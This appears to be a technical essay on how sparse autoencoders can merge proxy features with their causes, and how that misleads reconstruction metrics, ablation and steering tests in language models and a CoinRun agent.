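Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 for different types of SAE and prefer the type with the lowest error at a given L0. To test this practice, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct dictionary for the model with 50 features and limited its L0 to 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the same L0, even though all the trained SAE's latents were mixtures.

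Some of this gap may come from the offset, which the researchers set to zero in the correct SAE but which training could adjust in the other. But the pattern held at every L0 they tried below the true value of 11, so anyone using this kind of plot to choose between the two SAEs would have rejected the correct one.

Larger synthetic tests also show that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without learning the correct features, though correlation isn't always the cause. *SynthSAEBench* trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features. The SAEs that reconstructed the data best were a type that selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. They recovered the features poorly, apparently because they exploited small overlaps between the features' directions. Nested SAEs reconstructed the data less well but recovered the features best.

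Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct L0 on data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs therefore had enough latents and enough active at once, and hedging between correlated features can't explain their failures. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs fairly well while missing most of the features.

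Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. They forced the decoder directions of one SAE to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. That SAE still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the same type of SAE without the restriction.

Better reconstruction at the same sparsity can be a sign that an SAE is merging a proxy with its cause more. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for a coin and the end wall. The coin appears in a quarter of activations, the wall appears in 95% of those, and the wall never appears without the coin. If the latent writes only the coin, the average squared error is about 0.18, even with the best offset. If it writes almost as much wall as coin, the error is about 0.006. The merged latent's error is about 30 times smaller, even though that latent can't be used to tell the coin from the wall.

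## A simple proxy for a complex cause

The coin and the wall each have a single direction, but some causes are harder to represent. A language model can reason to the same answer through many different words, steps and changes of course, so its activations may vary over many directions. A word like "wait", which often appears when a model reconsiders, is simpler and could have its own direction. An SAE may then learn a latent for the word but none for the reasoning.

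*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) argues that sparsity favours latents that track a simple proxy instead of the complex cause. In its experiments, many latents that looked like reasoning features responded to a few words or a style of writing.

### Why the code keeps the word

Ma and colleagues represent an activation during reasoning as

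x = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for the proxy, such as "wait", which always has strength a. The vector g stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, with an average of zero and an average squared length of 1, and it varies equally over n directions that are perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. Here, b is the strength of the varying part, not the SAE's offset.

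They also assume that the SAE already has one latent for v₁ and one for each of the n directions. Without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct x exactly, so any reconstruction error must come from the penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, each component of the best L1 code can be found separately. The penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The proxy is one component of size a, so it loses only λ/2. The varying part has n components with a typical size of b/√n, so if n is large, most of them become zero.

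The theorem puts a limit on what remains. Let u = λ√n/(2b), which is the threshold λ/2 divided by the typical size of a component. The expected sum of squared activations for the varying part is then at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u

For fixed λ and b, this falls exponentially as n grows. The table gives an example with λ = 0.2 and a = b = 1, so the proxy and the varying part are equally strong. The proxy latent always fires at 0.9 and keeps 81% of the proxy's squared strength.

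| Directions (n) | Typical component | Share of squared strength kept | Theorem's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 85% | over 100% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 42% | over 100% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 15% | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Some of this loss is ordinary shrinkage, which also affects the surviving components. With 100 directions, the code still removes about 48% of the squared error from the varying part, but with 400 it removes only 8%.

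TopK SAEs show a weaker version of the effect. Ma and colleagues prove that k active latents can capture at most a share (k/n)(2 ln(2n) + 2) of the varying part, where n is the number of directions. For k = 64, this bound is above 100%, and so sets no limit, until n reaches about 1,100. If no other features compete for the 64 places, the true share is about 31% at that n and about 12% at n = 4,000.

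### A pure latent with the wrong label

Unlike a merged latent, the latent for "wait" can represent almost nothing but that word. Since g averages to zero, adding a fixed amount of it to the latent's decoder direction would usually make the reconstruction worse. The latent fires more often in reasoning text because "wait" is more common there, so a researcher looking for a reasoning feature may pick it and label it as one. Only the label would be wrong, since the latent detects "wait" and adds the direction for "wait" to the reconstruction.

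Absorption requires one feature to occur only with another, whereas the effect described by Ma and colleagues requires a cause that is spread thinly over many directions. New training data would also affect the two problems differently. Adding examples of "wait" without reasoning could help purify a merged latent, but it would not give the SAE a latent for reasoning if it had none.

A latent for a single word can still represent something the model uses. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, switched off latents that respond to one word or word fragment. This lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. Switching off a "wait" latent could therefore make a model write "wait" less often without showing anything about how it reasons.

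### Choosing the candidates

Researchers often look for reasoning latents by comparing activations on reasoning text with those on other text. Ma and colleagues did the same. Their reasoning text came from two datasets with written-out reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. The other text came from the Pile, a large general collection. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut each to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text.

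For each latent, they divided the difference between its averages on reasoning text and other text by the standard deviation. The result, Cohen's d, is a measure of effect size; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They kept the 100 latents with the largest values, which averaged between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments.

The 22 configurations in the study consist of

- seven combinations of model and layer, each with both reasoning datasets;
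- three further models, each with both datasets;
- two other ways of ranking the latents, tried on one model.

In the Gemma 3 models, the lists of 100 candidate latents from the two datasets had only 11 to 32 latents in common. A latent for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, so most candidates were probably responding to something more specific to one dataset.

### Three words in an ordinary passage

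To test the candidates, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage, and classified each latent by its strongest response. They counted a latent as context-dependent if the effect size was below 0.2 or not statistically significant.

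| Configurations | At least a small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 main | 45–90% of candidates | 23–66% |
| 6 with further models | 43–83% | 1–37% |
| 2 with other rankings | 95–96% | 59–65% |

The paper's headline figure of 45% to 90% covers only the main configurations and includes small effects. On average, 74% of the candidates in these configurations responded, and 44% had a large response. Chance explains little of this, although choosing the best of eight methods can exaggerate an effect. With 500 passages in each condition, an effect size of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so fewer than one latent in 100 should reach it by chance.

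Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) reproduced the result in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* by rerunning the procedure on a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Of 100 candidates, 79 responded to the inserted words, compared with 77 in the original.

It is less clear how closely the insertions imitate reasoning text. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But a few very active latents dominate these averages. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion raised the median only about a third of the way to its level on reasoning text.

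A latent that responds to "wait" could still represent backtracking, because the word is evidence that a change of mind is coming. Inserting the word may also change what the model expects to come next. But a large response to a few scattered words is evidence against calling the latent a reasoning feature, while a small response is only weak evidence against it.

### Counterexamples from a language model

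Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 context-dependent latents in each configuration. They showed a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of what activated a latent and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample.

- **False positives** were texts without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
- **False negatives** were paraphrases of reasoning text that kept the meaning but activated the latent to less than 5% of that maximum.

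The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three of each. Gemini also made the final judgement. It classified none of the 248 latents from the main configurations, or the 126 more from the other configurations, as genuine reasoning features.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on plans for answering a question, such as a plan for explaining the attention mechanism in image captioning. It also fired on directions for tourists who "first need to traverse the dense jungle path" to reach some ruins. According to Gemini, the latent detected a grammatical pattern in which a purpose comes before the steps it requires. Another latent fired on first-person reasoning through a subtraction problem, but not on a paraphrase explaining that the problem required subtracting 4 from 7.

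The interpretation of these examples depends heavily on what counts as reasoning. Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on text that merely contains its typical phrases, and keep firing under any paraphrase that preserves the logic. Both latents fail this test. But directions through a jungle are a plan, so the first latent might represent planning. The subtraction paraphrase keeps the arithmetic but removes the deliberation about what to do next, so a latent for such deliberation should not fire on it.

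The standard also doesn't account for how rare the errors are. A latent could be right on nearly all ordinary text and still fail because a capable language model found a few exceptions in dozens of attempts. Running the same search on latents for an undisputed concept, such as a programming language, would show how many of those pass. Without that comparison, the result of zero out of 248 shows that these latents can be wrong, but not that they are worse than others.

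### Steering with the candidates

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three candidate latents, at twice the latent's maximum activation. They tested the steered model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
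| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

A fall of 24 points on GPQA is large, though the abstract calls these changes minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so two of the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general, so the lower scores are weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning.

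Improvements in accuracy can be just as uninformative. Lin and colleagues steered the DeepSeek-trained Llama model with a latent chosen for its response to reasoning words, and the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 90.4%. Steering a large random set of latents instead raised accuracy to 90.1%.

### A proxy for harmful intent

The same kind of comparison can reveal a proxy even simpler than a word. Lin and colleagues examined a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests by wrapping them in other text. The defence selects latents that respond differently to a harmful request when it is inside a jailbreak. A natural interpretation is that these latents detect harmful intent.

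Of the 25 selected latents, 21 fired almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request. In a jailbreak, the request no longer comes first, so these latents don't fire. Although they detect a position in the prompt rather than harm, steering with them raised the share of safe responses to a new type of jailbreak from 51% to 91%. Steering with the four latents that responded to content left the share at 50%, and steering with a random direction of the same strength as the 21 raised it to 63%.

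### Does reasoning have a direction of its own?

The theorem assumes that g averages to zero, so the examples of reasoning in this model have no direction in common apart from the proxy. If they shared another direction, an L1 code would keep it for the same reason that it keeps "wait". Because the theorem assumes there is no such direction, it can't show whether real reasoning has one.

Some researchers assume the opposite. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) assumes that each basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction and uses SAEs to find it. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses SAE latents for particular reasoning strategies to control which one a model follows. Both papers could be right about narrow behaviours, such as backtracking, even if reasoning as a whole has no direction.

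The theorem also requires the variation to be spread thinly across the n directions in every activation. Suppose instead that each piece of reasoning used just one direction, at full strength. With the numbers from the table, the code would keep 81% of the varying part however large n was. But each direction's latent would fire on only one in n examples, so a comparison with ordinary text would still rank the "wait" latent first. The SAE would then represent the reasoning well, but the method of choosing candidates would miss it.

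The experiments don't show which of these happened, because they used existing SAEs and did not vary the sparsity penalty or the number of directions. Two collections of text differ in vocabulary, so a search for the largest differences may find word latents even if the SAE also has latents that track reasoning better. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests. They also acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning. Their results don't rule out merging, because a latent of this second kind would be a merged latent.

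Even latents that respond to inserted words seem to depend on more than those words. Lin and colleagues measured how sensitive each latent's activation was to every token in the preceding text. In the layer where they repeated the insertion test, word-driven latents were influenced by the equivalent of about 21 equally weighted tokens, compared with about 26 for context-dependent latents. The difference is small but fairly consistent, since the context-dependent latent had the wider spread of influence in 73% of pairs. Latents with a wider spread were also slightly more robust to paraphrase.

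### Encoding whole passages

An SAE that encodes one token at a time may be poorly suited to finding reasoning. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) instead encodes a whole reasoning step together with the steps before it, so the latents represent what the new step adds.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before giving them to the SAE, which weakens brief signals. In a 64-token passage, a feature present on only one token keeps 1/64 of its strength, and variation that is independent from token to token shrinks to about an eighth, while a feature present throughout keeps its full strength. If reasoning has a component that stays stable for a whole passage, this kind of SAE should find it more easily.

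To test this, Wang and colleagues looked for the best latent for backtracking in each SAE. A language model then rewrote 100 new passages to keep the backtracking but remove the words that usually signal it. The latent from the SAE trained on averages detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while those from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The detection thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 5% of ordinary text, so the token-level latents did no better than chance.

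This is the best evidence here that an SAE can represent a reasoning behaviour apart from its usual words, but the comparison favoured the new method because the removed words included those that had triggered the token-level latents. Results across all five types of reasoning in the study were also less striking. The overall score averages how often a latent detects reasoning without cue words and how often it ignores cue words without reasoning, so a latent that never fires scores 50%. An ordinary Batch TopK SAE scored 47%. A variant trained both to reconstruct a passage's average and to predict a neighbouring passage's average scored between 59% and 64% in three of its settings.

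A language model wrote the test passages, which describe someone revising a plan. A latent that detects them may represent stories about changed plans. Such a latent would capture more than the word "wait", but not necessarily how the model reconsiders its own answer.

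## What tests on a merged latent can show

Suppose researchers find a latent that fires whenever a coin lies beside the end wall, and they want to know whether the agent uses the coin or the wall. They can look at which inputs activate the latent, ablate it by setting its activation to zero, or steer with it by adding its decoder direction to the model's activations. If the latent merges the coin and the wall, none of these tests can answer the question, because each one measures or changes both together.

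### Three models with the same results

Three models could use the same activation, x = c + p, in different ways, where c is the cause and p is the proxy, each at strength 1.

- **Model A** uses only the cause. Its output is 2(c · x).
- **Model B** uses only the proxy. Its output is 2(p · x).
- **Model C** uses both equally. Its output is (c + p) · x.

In CoinRun, the output could be how strongly the agent favours moving right. The SAE has a single merged latent, with decoder direction (c + p)/√2.

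| Test | Model A (cause) | Model B (proxy) | Model C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the merged latent on c + p | √2 | √2 | √2 |
| Output on c + p | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output on c + p after ablating the latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on c + p after steering by one unit | 2 + √2 | 2 + √2 | 2 + √2 |
| Output on c alone | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Ablation removes all of c + p, so the models have nothing left to respond to. Steering adds 1/√2 each of the cause and the proxy, which raises every output by √2. The latent's activation is also the same in all three cases, because it depends on x and not on how the model uses x. Only an input with the cause alone distinguishes the models.

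The same holds for any model that gives the cause a weight a and the proxy a weight b. On inputs with equal amounts of both, every test of the merged latent depends on a + b. The three models have weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A model with weights (5, −3), which is attracted to coins and repelled by walls, would give the same results. Testing more levels or steering more strongly wouldn't help, because both change the amount of c + p but not the proportions of c and p.

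If ablating the merged latent lowers the output, the model uses at least one of the two features. But if ablation has no effect, the model could still use both. For example, an agent that favours coins that are not beside a wall might have the output 2 + 2(c · x) − 2(p · x). When x = c + p, the last two terms cancel, so the output is 2 both before and after ablation.

Ablation can also miss a feature when other latents carry the same information, which is why *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, avoids ablation. The model may also recover the information from another token.

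Barez and colleagues recommend checking a latent for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The merged latent passes on necessity in all three models, because ablating it removes the behaviour. It also passes on sufficiency, because adding it to an empty activation at its usual strength produces an output of 2. Specificity requires the latent's effect to match the concept in its label. The merged latent should fail this check, but it doesn't on ordinary levels, because the coin and the wall both lead the agent to the right, so the effect fits either label.

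One kind of separated input may not be enough to tell the models apart. An "either" model, which outputs twice the larger of c · x and p · x, needs only one of the features. A "both" model, which outputs twice the smaller, needs both. These two models give the same results as models A, B and C in every test on c + p. On the cause alone, the "either" model outputs 2, like A, and the "both" model outputs 0, like B. Researchers also need an input with the proxy alone, on which A outputs 0 but the "either" model outputs 2, and B outputs 2 but the "both" model outputs 0.

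### What the error term carries

When the input contains only the cause, a merged latent with encoder direction (c + p)/√2 fires at 1/√2 and writes (c + p)/2. The SAE error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, is therefore c − (c + p)/2 = (c − p)/2. Each model's output is the sum of its responses to the latent's write and the error term.

| Part of the activation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
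|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, (c + p)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE error term, (c − p)/2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Whole activation, c | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The whole difference between the models comes from the error term. This would be true for any encoder, because the merged latent can only write multiples of c + p, and the three models respond to those in the same way.

Researchers usually keep the error term when they intervene on a latent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) encode the activation, change one latent, decode the result and add back the original error, so that poor reconstruction doesn't affect the outcome. But in this example, adding back the error also preserves the part of the activation that distinguishes the models. Ablating the merged latent on an input with the cause alone lowers the outputs from 2, 0 and 1 to 1, −1 and 0. The drop is 1 in every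 model, so the size of the ablation effect doesn't distinguish the models even on a separated input, but their outputs before the intervention do.

Leaving out the error term would be worse, because all three models would then give 1. A researcher studying the reconstructed version of model B would find that it responds to coins, although the real model ignores them.

A good reconstruction score doesn't rule out a merged latent, because the error is zero on every training activation of the form m(c + p). When the cause appears alone, the squared error is half of the activation's squared length. A large rise in error on inputs where the cause and proxy appear separately is therefore a reason to suspect a merged latent.

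Reconstruction error is only a reason to suspect merging, because SAE errors have many sources. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation can predict a large part of the error in language-model SAEs. The error in the example is also linear. If the cause has direction c and strength r, and the proxy has direction p and strength s, the error is (r − s)(c − p)/2. But an SAE that left out a direction would also produce a linear error, so the finding is compatible with merging but isn't evidence for it.

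### How absorption misleads ablation

With absorption, the SAE has two latents that a researcher can ablate separately. But on an input with both features, only one latent fires, and it writes both features. The table shows what happens to models A and B under full absorption, for both orders of co-occurrence.

| In the SAE's training data | What the model uses | Ablating "coin" | Ablating "end wall" | Apparent answer |
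|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only with coin | coin (A) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0 | wall (wrong) |
| Wall only with coin | wall (B) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0 | wall (right) |
| Coin only with wall | coin (A) | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | coin (right) |
| Coin only with wall | wall (B) | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | coin (wrong) |

The goal an agent appears to have depends on the SAE's training data, not on the model. If the wall occurs only with the coin in that data, ablation makes an agent that seeks coins appear to pursue the wall. If the coin occurs only with the wall, an agent that runs to the wall appears to pursue the coin. The second mistake is worse for safety because the agent seems to have the intended goal.

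Adding a few levels with a coin and no wall can make the first mistake more convincing. On those levels, ablating the "coin" latent lowers model A's output from 2 to 0. A researcher might conclude that the agent follows coins in the open and walls near the end of a level, when it follows coins everywhere.

SHIFT, a method in which people switch off latents whose labels look irrelevant to a task, can lead to the same error. In an agent that seeks coins, switching off a merged latent labelled "end wall" would also remove the coin signal on every level where the coin and the wall appear together.

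Steering is more informative than ablation here, because full absorption leaves one latent with a pure decoder direction. If the wall occurs only with the coin, the "coin" latent writes only c, even though it is inactive when both features are present. Adding one unit of it raises the output of model A by 2 and leaves model B unchanged. If instead the coin occurs only with the wall, the "end wall" latent is the pure one. But steering only helps a researcher who has reason to believe that the direction is pure, and it produces activations with an unusually strong coin signal. The projection test on "short", which removed one feature's direction from a latent, relied on similar knowledge.

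Partial absorption causes smaller errors. In the toy run where the proxy occurred alone 5% of the time, the proxy latent wrote a third as much of the cause as of the proxy. With those latents, ablating "coin" would lower model A's output by about 1.33, and ablating "end wall" would lower it by about 0.67. For model B, the drops would be 0 and 2. The results now distinguish the two models, but they suggest that model A gets a third of its output from the wall, which it does not use.

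### Identifiability

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of problem with the concept of identifiability. Hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart with the evidence they have form an equivalence class. The evidence identifies a quantity only if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value. Models A, B and C are in the same class for anyone who can only switch the merged latent on and off. Such a researcher can identify the sum of the weights within a model, but not the weight on the coin.

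Joshi and colleagues combine this with three levels of causal question distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the merged latent, they would be:

- **Association.** Does the latent tend to fire when the agent moves right?
- **Intervention.** Does ablating the latent change how the agent moves?
- **Counterfactual.** On this particular level, would the agent have moved differently if the coin had been elsewhere?

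Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the methods established. They caution that verbs such as "encodes" have no settled meaning in the field, so the researchers behind many of these papers may have intended a weaker claim.

Ablating the merged latent is an intervention, so it is at the same level as the question "What happens if only the coin signal disappears?" But it doesn't answer that question, because the researcher has intervened on the merged latent and not on the coin signal alone. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap and distinguish it from a mismatch between levels.

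Joshi and colleagues give an example involving sentiment and topic. A sparse shift autoencoder, a variant that learns from the differences between the activations for paired texts, can provably recover sentiment if the pairs vary enough in the right ways. But if every change in sentiment comes with a change in topic, it won't represent either one separately. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, moving the coin can distinguish the coin from the wall.

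Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. CoinRun is unusual because an experimenter can rebuild the same level with the coin in another place. Changing only the sentiment of a paragraph is much harder.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) makes the argument more formally. It proves that observing a model's activations and outputs can show how the output responds to changes only in the directions along which the activations vary. If c and p always appear in equal amounts, adding any multiple of (c − p) · x to the output changes nothing that a researcher could observe. The effect of steering along c alone could therefore have any size and either sign. In the paper's simplest example, the activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the model uses only the second.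 A researcher who used the observed data to predict the effect of changing only the first number would expect the output to change by the same amount, but it doesn't change.

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, found the same obstacle when trying to learn features that determine an image's label. If one pixel is always a fixed function of the others, the data can't show what would happen if it weren't. They therefore limit their method to features that can take every combination of values, which excludes a perfect proxy. In their running example, grass often accompanies dogs in photographs but also appears without them, and researchers need the photographs without dogs to establish that grass doesn't make an image a dog picture.

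According to Mueller and colleagues, a couple of exceptions are in principle enough to separate two concepts that are otherwise fully correlated. But an SAE with an L1 penalty may need far more exceptions to separate them. A researcher who has a few exceptions may therefore learn more by running the model on them than by adding them to the SAE's training data.

### Side effects of steering

Experiments by Mueller and colleagues suggest that side effects from steering are not a good way to detect merging, even though steering with a merged latent should affect two concepts.

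The researchers generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They also controlled how strongly positive sentiment was correlated with science as the subject. Most latents responded to only one concept, although many latents often responded to the same one. The researchers then steered with the best latent for each concept and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts.

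The researchers defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 in the 12 configurations they reported, so the combined side effects were larger on average than the intended effect in all of them. But this had little to do with correlation in the SAE's training data. When they raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9, selectivity improved in four of six comparisons and got worse in two. Side effects on a second concept are therefore weak evidence that a latent is merged.

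Some of the side effects may come from the strength of the steering, which set each latent to five times its highest activation. Guo and colleagues compared the effects of steering with predictions from gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes as its activations change. The two agreed almost exactly at small strengths, and they still nearly always agreed on the direction of the effect at about a latent's highest activation. At five times that strength, the predictions were badly wrong for most latents. Strong steering may therefore show how the model behaves far from its normal activations, which is a poor guide to what it uses on ordinary inputs.

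### Reading the answer from the weights

Researchers have all the weights that turn x into an output, and these weights differ between models A, B and C, so one might object that nothing about a neural network is hidden.

The gradient of the output with respect to x is 2c in model A, 2p in model B and c + p in model C, and computers can calculate gradients quickly. Guo and colleagues tested gradients in four language models. For ablations of single latents that had an effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while a regression on observed activations did so in only 17% to 35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression, which used only the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for latents that fired elsewhere, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer.

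However, these gradients predict the effect of a latent, not of each feature inside it. The gradient's component along the merged latent's decoder direction is √2 in all three models. The remainder is c − p in model A, p − c in model B and zero in model C. A researcher who knew only the merged direction could therefore recognise model C, but couldn't tell A from B, because their remainders differ only in sign. Telling them apart requires knowing c or p separately, to determine which end of the remaining direction represents the coin. In this example, a single activation from a level with a coin and no wall would be enough.

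This would be harder in a real network. The gradient would also include the model's response to every other feature, so there is always a remainder, and even model C would be difficult to recognise. In a nonlinear model, the gradient changes from one input to the next. The weights contain the answer, but researchers need separate examples of the cause and the proxy to interpret them.

### When the model has merged the features

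So far, only the SAE has merged c and p. If the model itself has also merged them into a single direction u, as some toy models did with pairs of features, the merged latent describes the model correctly.

If u is (c + p)/√2, every activation in this plane is a multiple of c + p. Models A, B and C respond identically to these activations, so they would no longer differ in any meaningful way. The question of whether the later layers use c or p has no answer, because they never receive one without the other. We can still ask what in the input produces u. The earlier layers might respond to coins, to walls or to either, and an agent would behave very differently in these cases once the coin moved. Only its behaviour on inputs where the coin and wall are apart can show which of these the earlier layers respond to.

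Separated inputs can also show whether the SAE or the model merged the coin and the wall. If the SAE merged them, a coin alone and a wall alone produce activations in different directions, and the SAE reconstructs both badly. If the model merged them, any activations they produce lie along the same direction, and the SAE reconstructs them well. Researchers can skip this test in a toy model because they know the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their toy features separate directions, so the mixing they found must have come from the SAE.

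A model can also merge features to different degrees. Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. The networks arranged features by which ones were active together, so that overlap between related features helped the network instead of adding noise. This arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The directions of a cause and its proxy may therefore overlap in a real model, although we assume here that c and p are perpendicular.

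Testing the features separately distinguishes the models less clearly when the feature directions overlap. Suppose c and p have a cosine similarity of 0.5. On c + p, the three models all give 3, and on the cause alone they give 2, 1 and 1.5. The gap between models A and B is half of what it was with perpendicular directions, and model B responds to a coin even though it reads only the wall direction. As the similarity approaches 1, the gap disappears and the model has merged the features completely.

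### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A merged latent can make a model seem to use a feature that it ignores. Tests can also fail in the opposite way, when ablating a latent does nothing even though its decoder direction matches a feature almost perfectly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit published in July 2026, looked for such latents in a toy model that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of the features well.

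The audit covered two TopK SAEs, each with 128 latents. For every feature, it found the latent with the most similar decoder direction and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 as a match. It then presented the feature alone in 500 inputs and called the latent causally inert if it fired on none of them.

| SAE | Matched features (of 22) | Causally inert |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained, k = 4 | 22 | 2 (9%) |
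| Degraded, k = 13 | 18 | 3 (17%) |

The two inert latents in the well-trained SAE had similarities above 0.999, so a stricter threshold would not have excluded them.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for the degraded SAE, up to 77%, but this doesn't describe well-matched latents. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 latents never fired, and it includes each feature's nearest latent, however poor the match. Only one of the 17 was above the threshold. The degraded SAE's results were also unstable, with an average of 11% of features matched in the first experiments and 82% in the rerun.

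All five inert matches in the table arose because the toy model had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Since activations can't be negative, each latent fired for only one feature in its pair. It still counted as a match for both because the audit ignored the sign of the similarity. A signed comparison would have rejected these matches, so they are partly a product of the scoring method. The audit describes this scoring as typical of the field and recommends recording the sign and checking whether a latent fires before relying on a match.

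Ablating these latents had no effect on the silent feature, but steering one of them to a negative value, which it could never reach by itself, raised the output for the silent feature by 310 times the average change in the outputs for other features. A latent that is useless for detecting a feature can therefore still be effective for controlling it.

The audit would miss absorption. An absorbed "coin" latent fires whenever a coin appears alone, so it would pass a test that presents each feature in isolation, even if it did not fire on the 95% of coins that lie beside a wall. To detect absorption, researchers would also have to measure how often the latent fires on coins in ordinary levels.

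The evidence from a language model is limited. The audit compared 83 concepts with the latents of a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. It had to lower the matching threshold to 0.5 because it could only estimate the concepts' directions from example sentences. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents was inert. One latent was the nearest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It could be a merged latent, or the estimated directions may have shared something unrelated to the concepts.

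## Training methods meant to keep features apart

Ablation and steering would be more informative if the SAE had not merged the coin and the wall. Researchers have tried to prevent merging by changing how SAEs encode activations and what the training loss penalises. Most of these changes target either absorption or hedging, and some reduce one but worsen the other.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

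Absorption requires the cause latent's encoder direction to have a negative proxy component that its decoder direction lacks. A tied SAE rules this out by using the same direction for both. A latent with direction c responds equally to c and c + p, since c · c and c · (c + p) are both 1, so no threshold can turn it off for only one of them. Subtracting some of p from the direction would turn the latent off for c + p, but it would then add negative p to the reconstruction whenever the cause appeared alone.

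Tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption in the four-feature toy model. *Broken Latents* reports that tying also removed it with eight latents for four features, two of which occurred only when a third was present.

These successes may not extend to a proxy that nearly always accompanies its cause. In the four-feature model, the child appeared only 20% of the time the parent did. A tied SAE can also reconstruct c and c + p perfectly with two diagonal latents, (c + p)/√2 and (c − p)/√2.

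| Activation | L1 with latents along c and p | L1 with diagonal latents |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1.41 |
| c + p | 2 | 1.41 |

The diagonals have a lower average L1 than the separate latents when the proxy accompanies the cause more than about 41% of the time. At 95%, the averages are 1.41 for the diagonals and 1.95 for the separate latents. Turning the latents gradually towards the diagonals raises the L1 at first, which could keep training at the correct solution. At 95%, however, this barrier is less than two degrees wide.

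Tying also fails when there are fewer latents than features, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. In the run where feature 12 had no latent of its own, the latents that had taken in part of it fired strongly on their main feature and weakly when feature 12 appeared without it. The researchers penalized any input that activated a latent to less than 70% of its recent maximum. This gave clean latents in the toy model, although in one run the SAE stopped representing feature 6, the most important feature for reconstruction. The penalty works only if feature 12 sometimes appears without the main feature, since only those inputs produce the weak activations.

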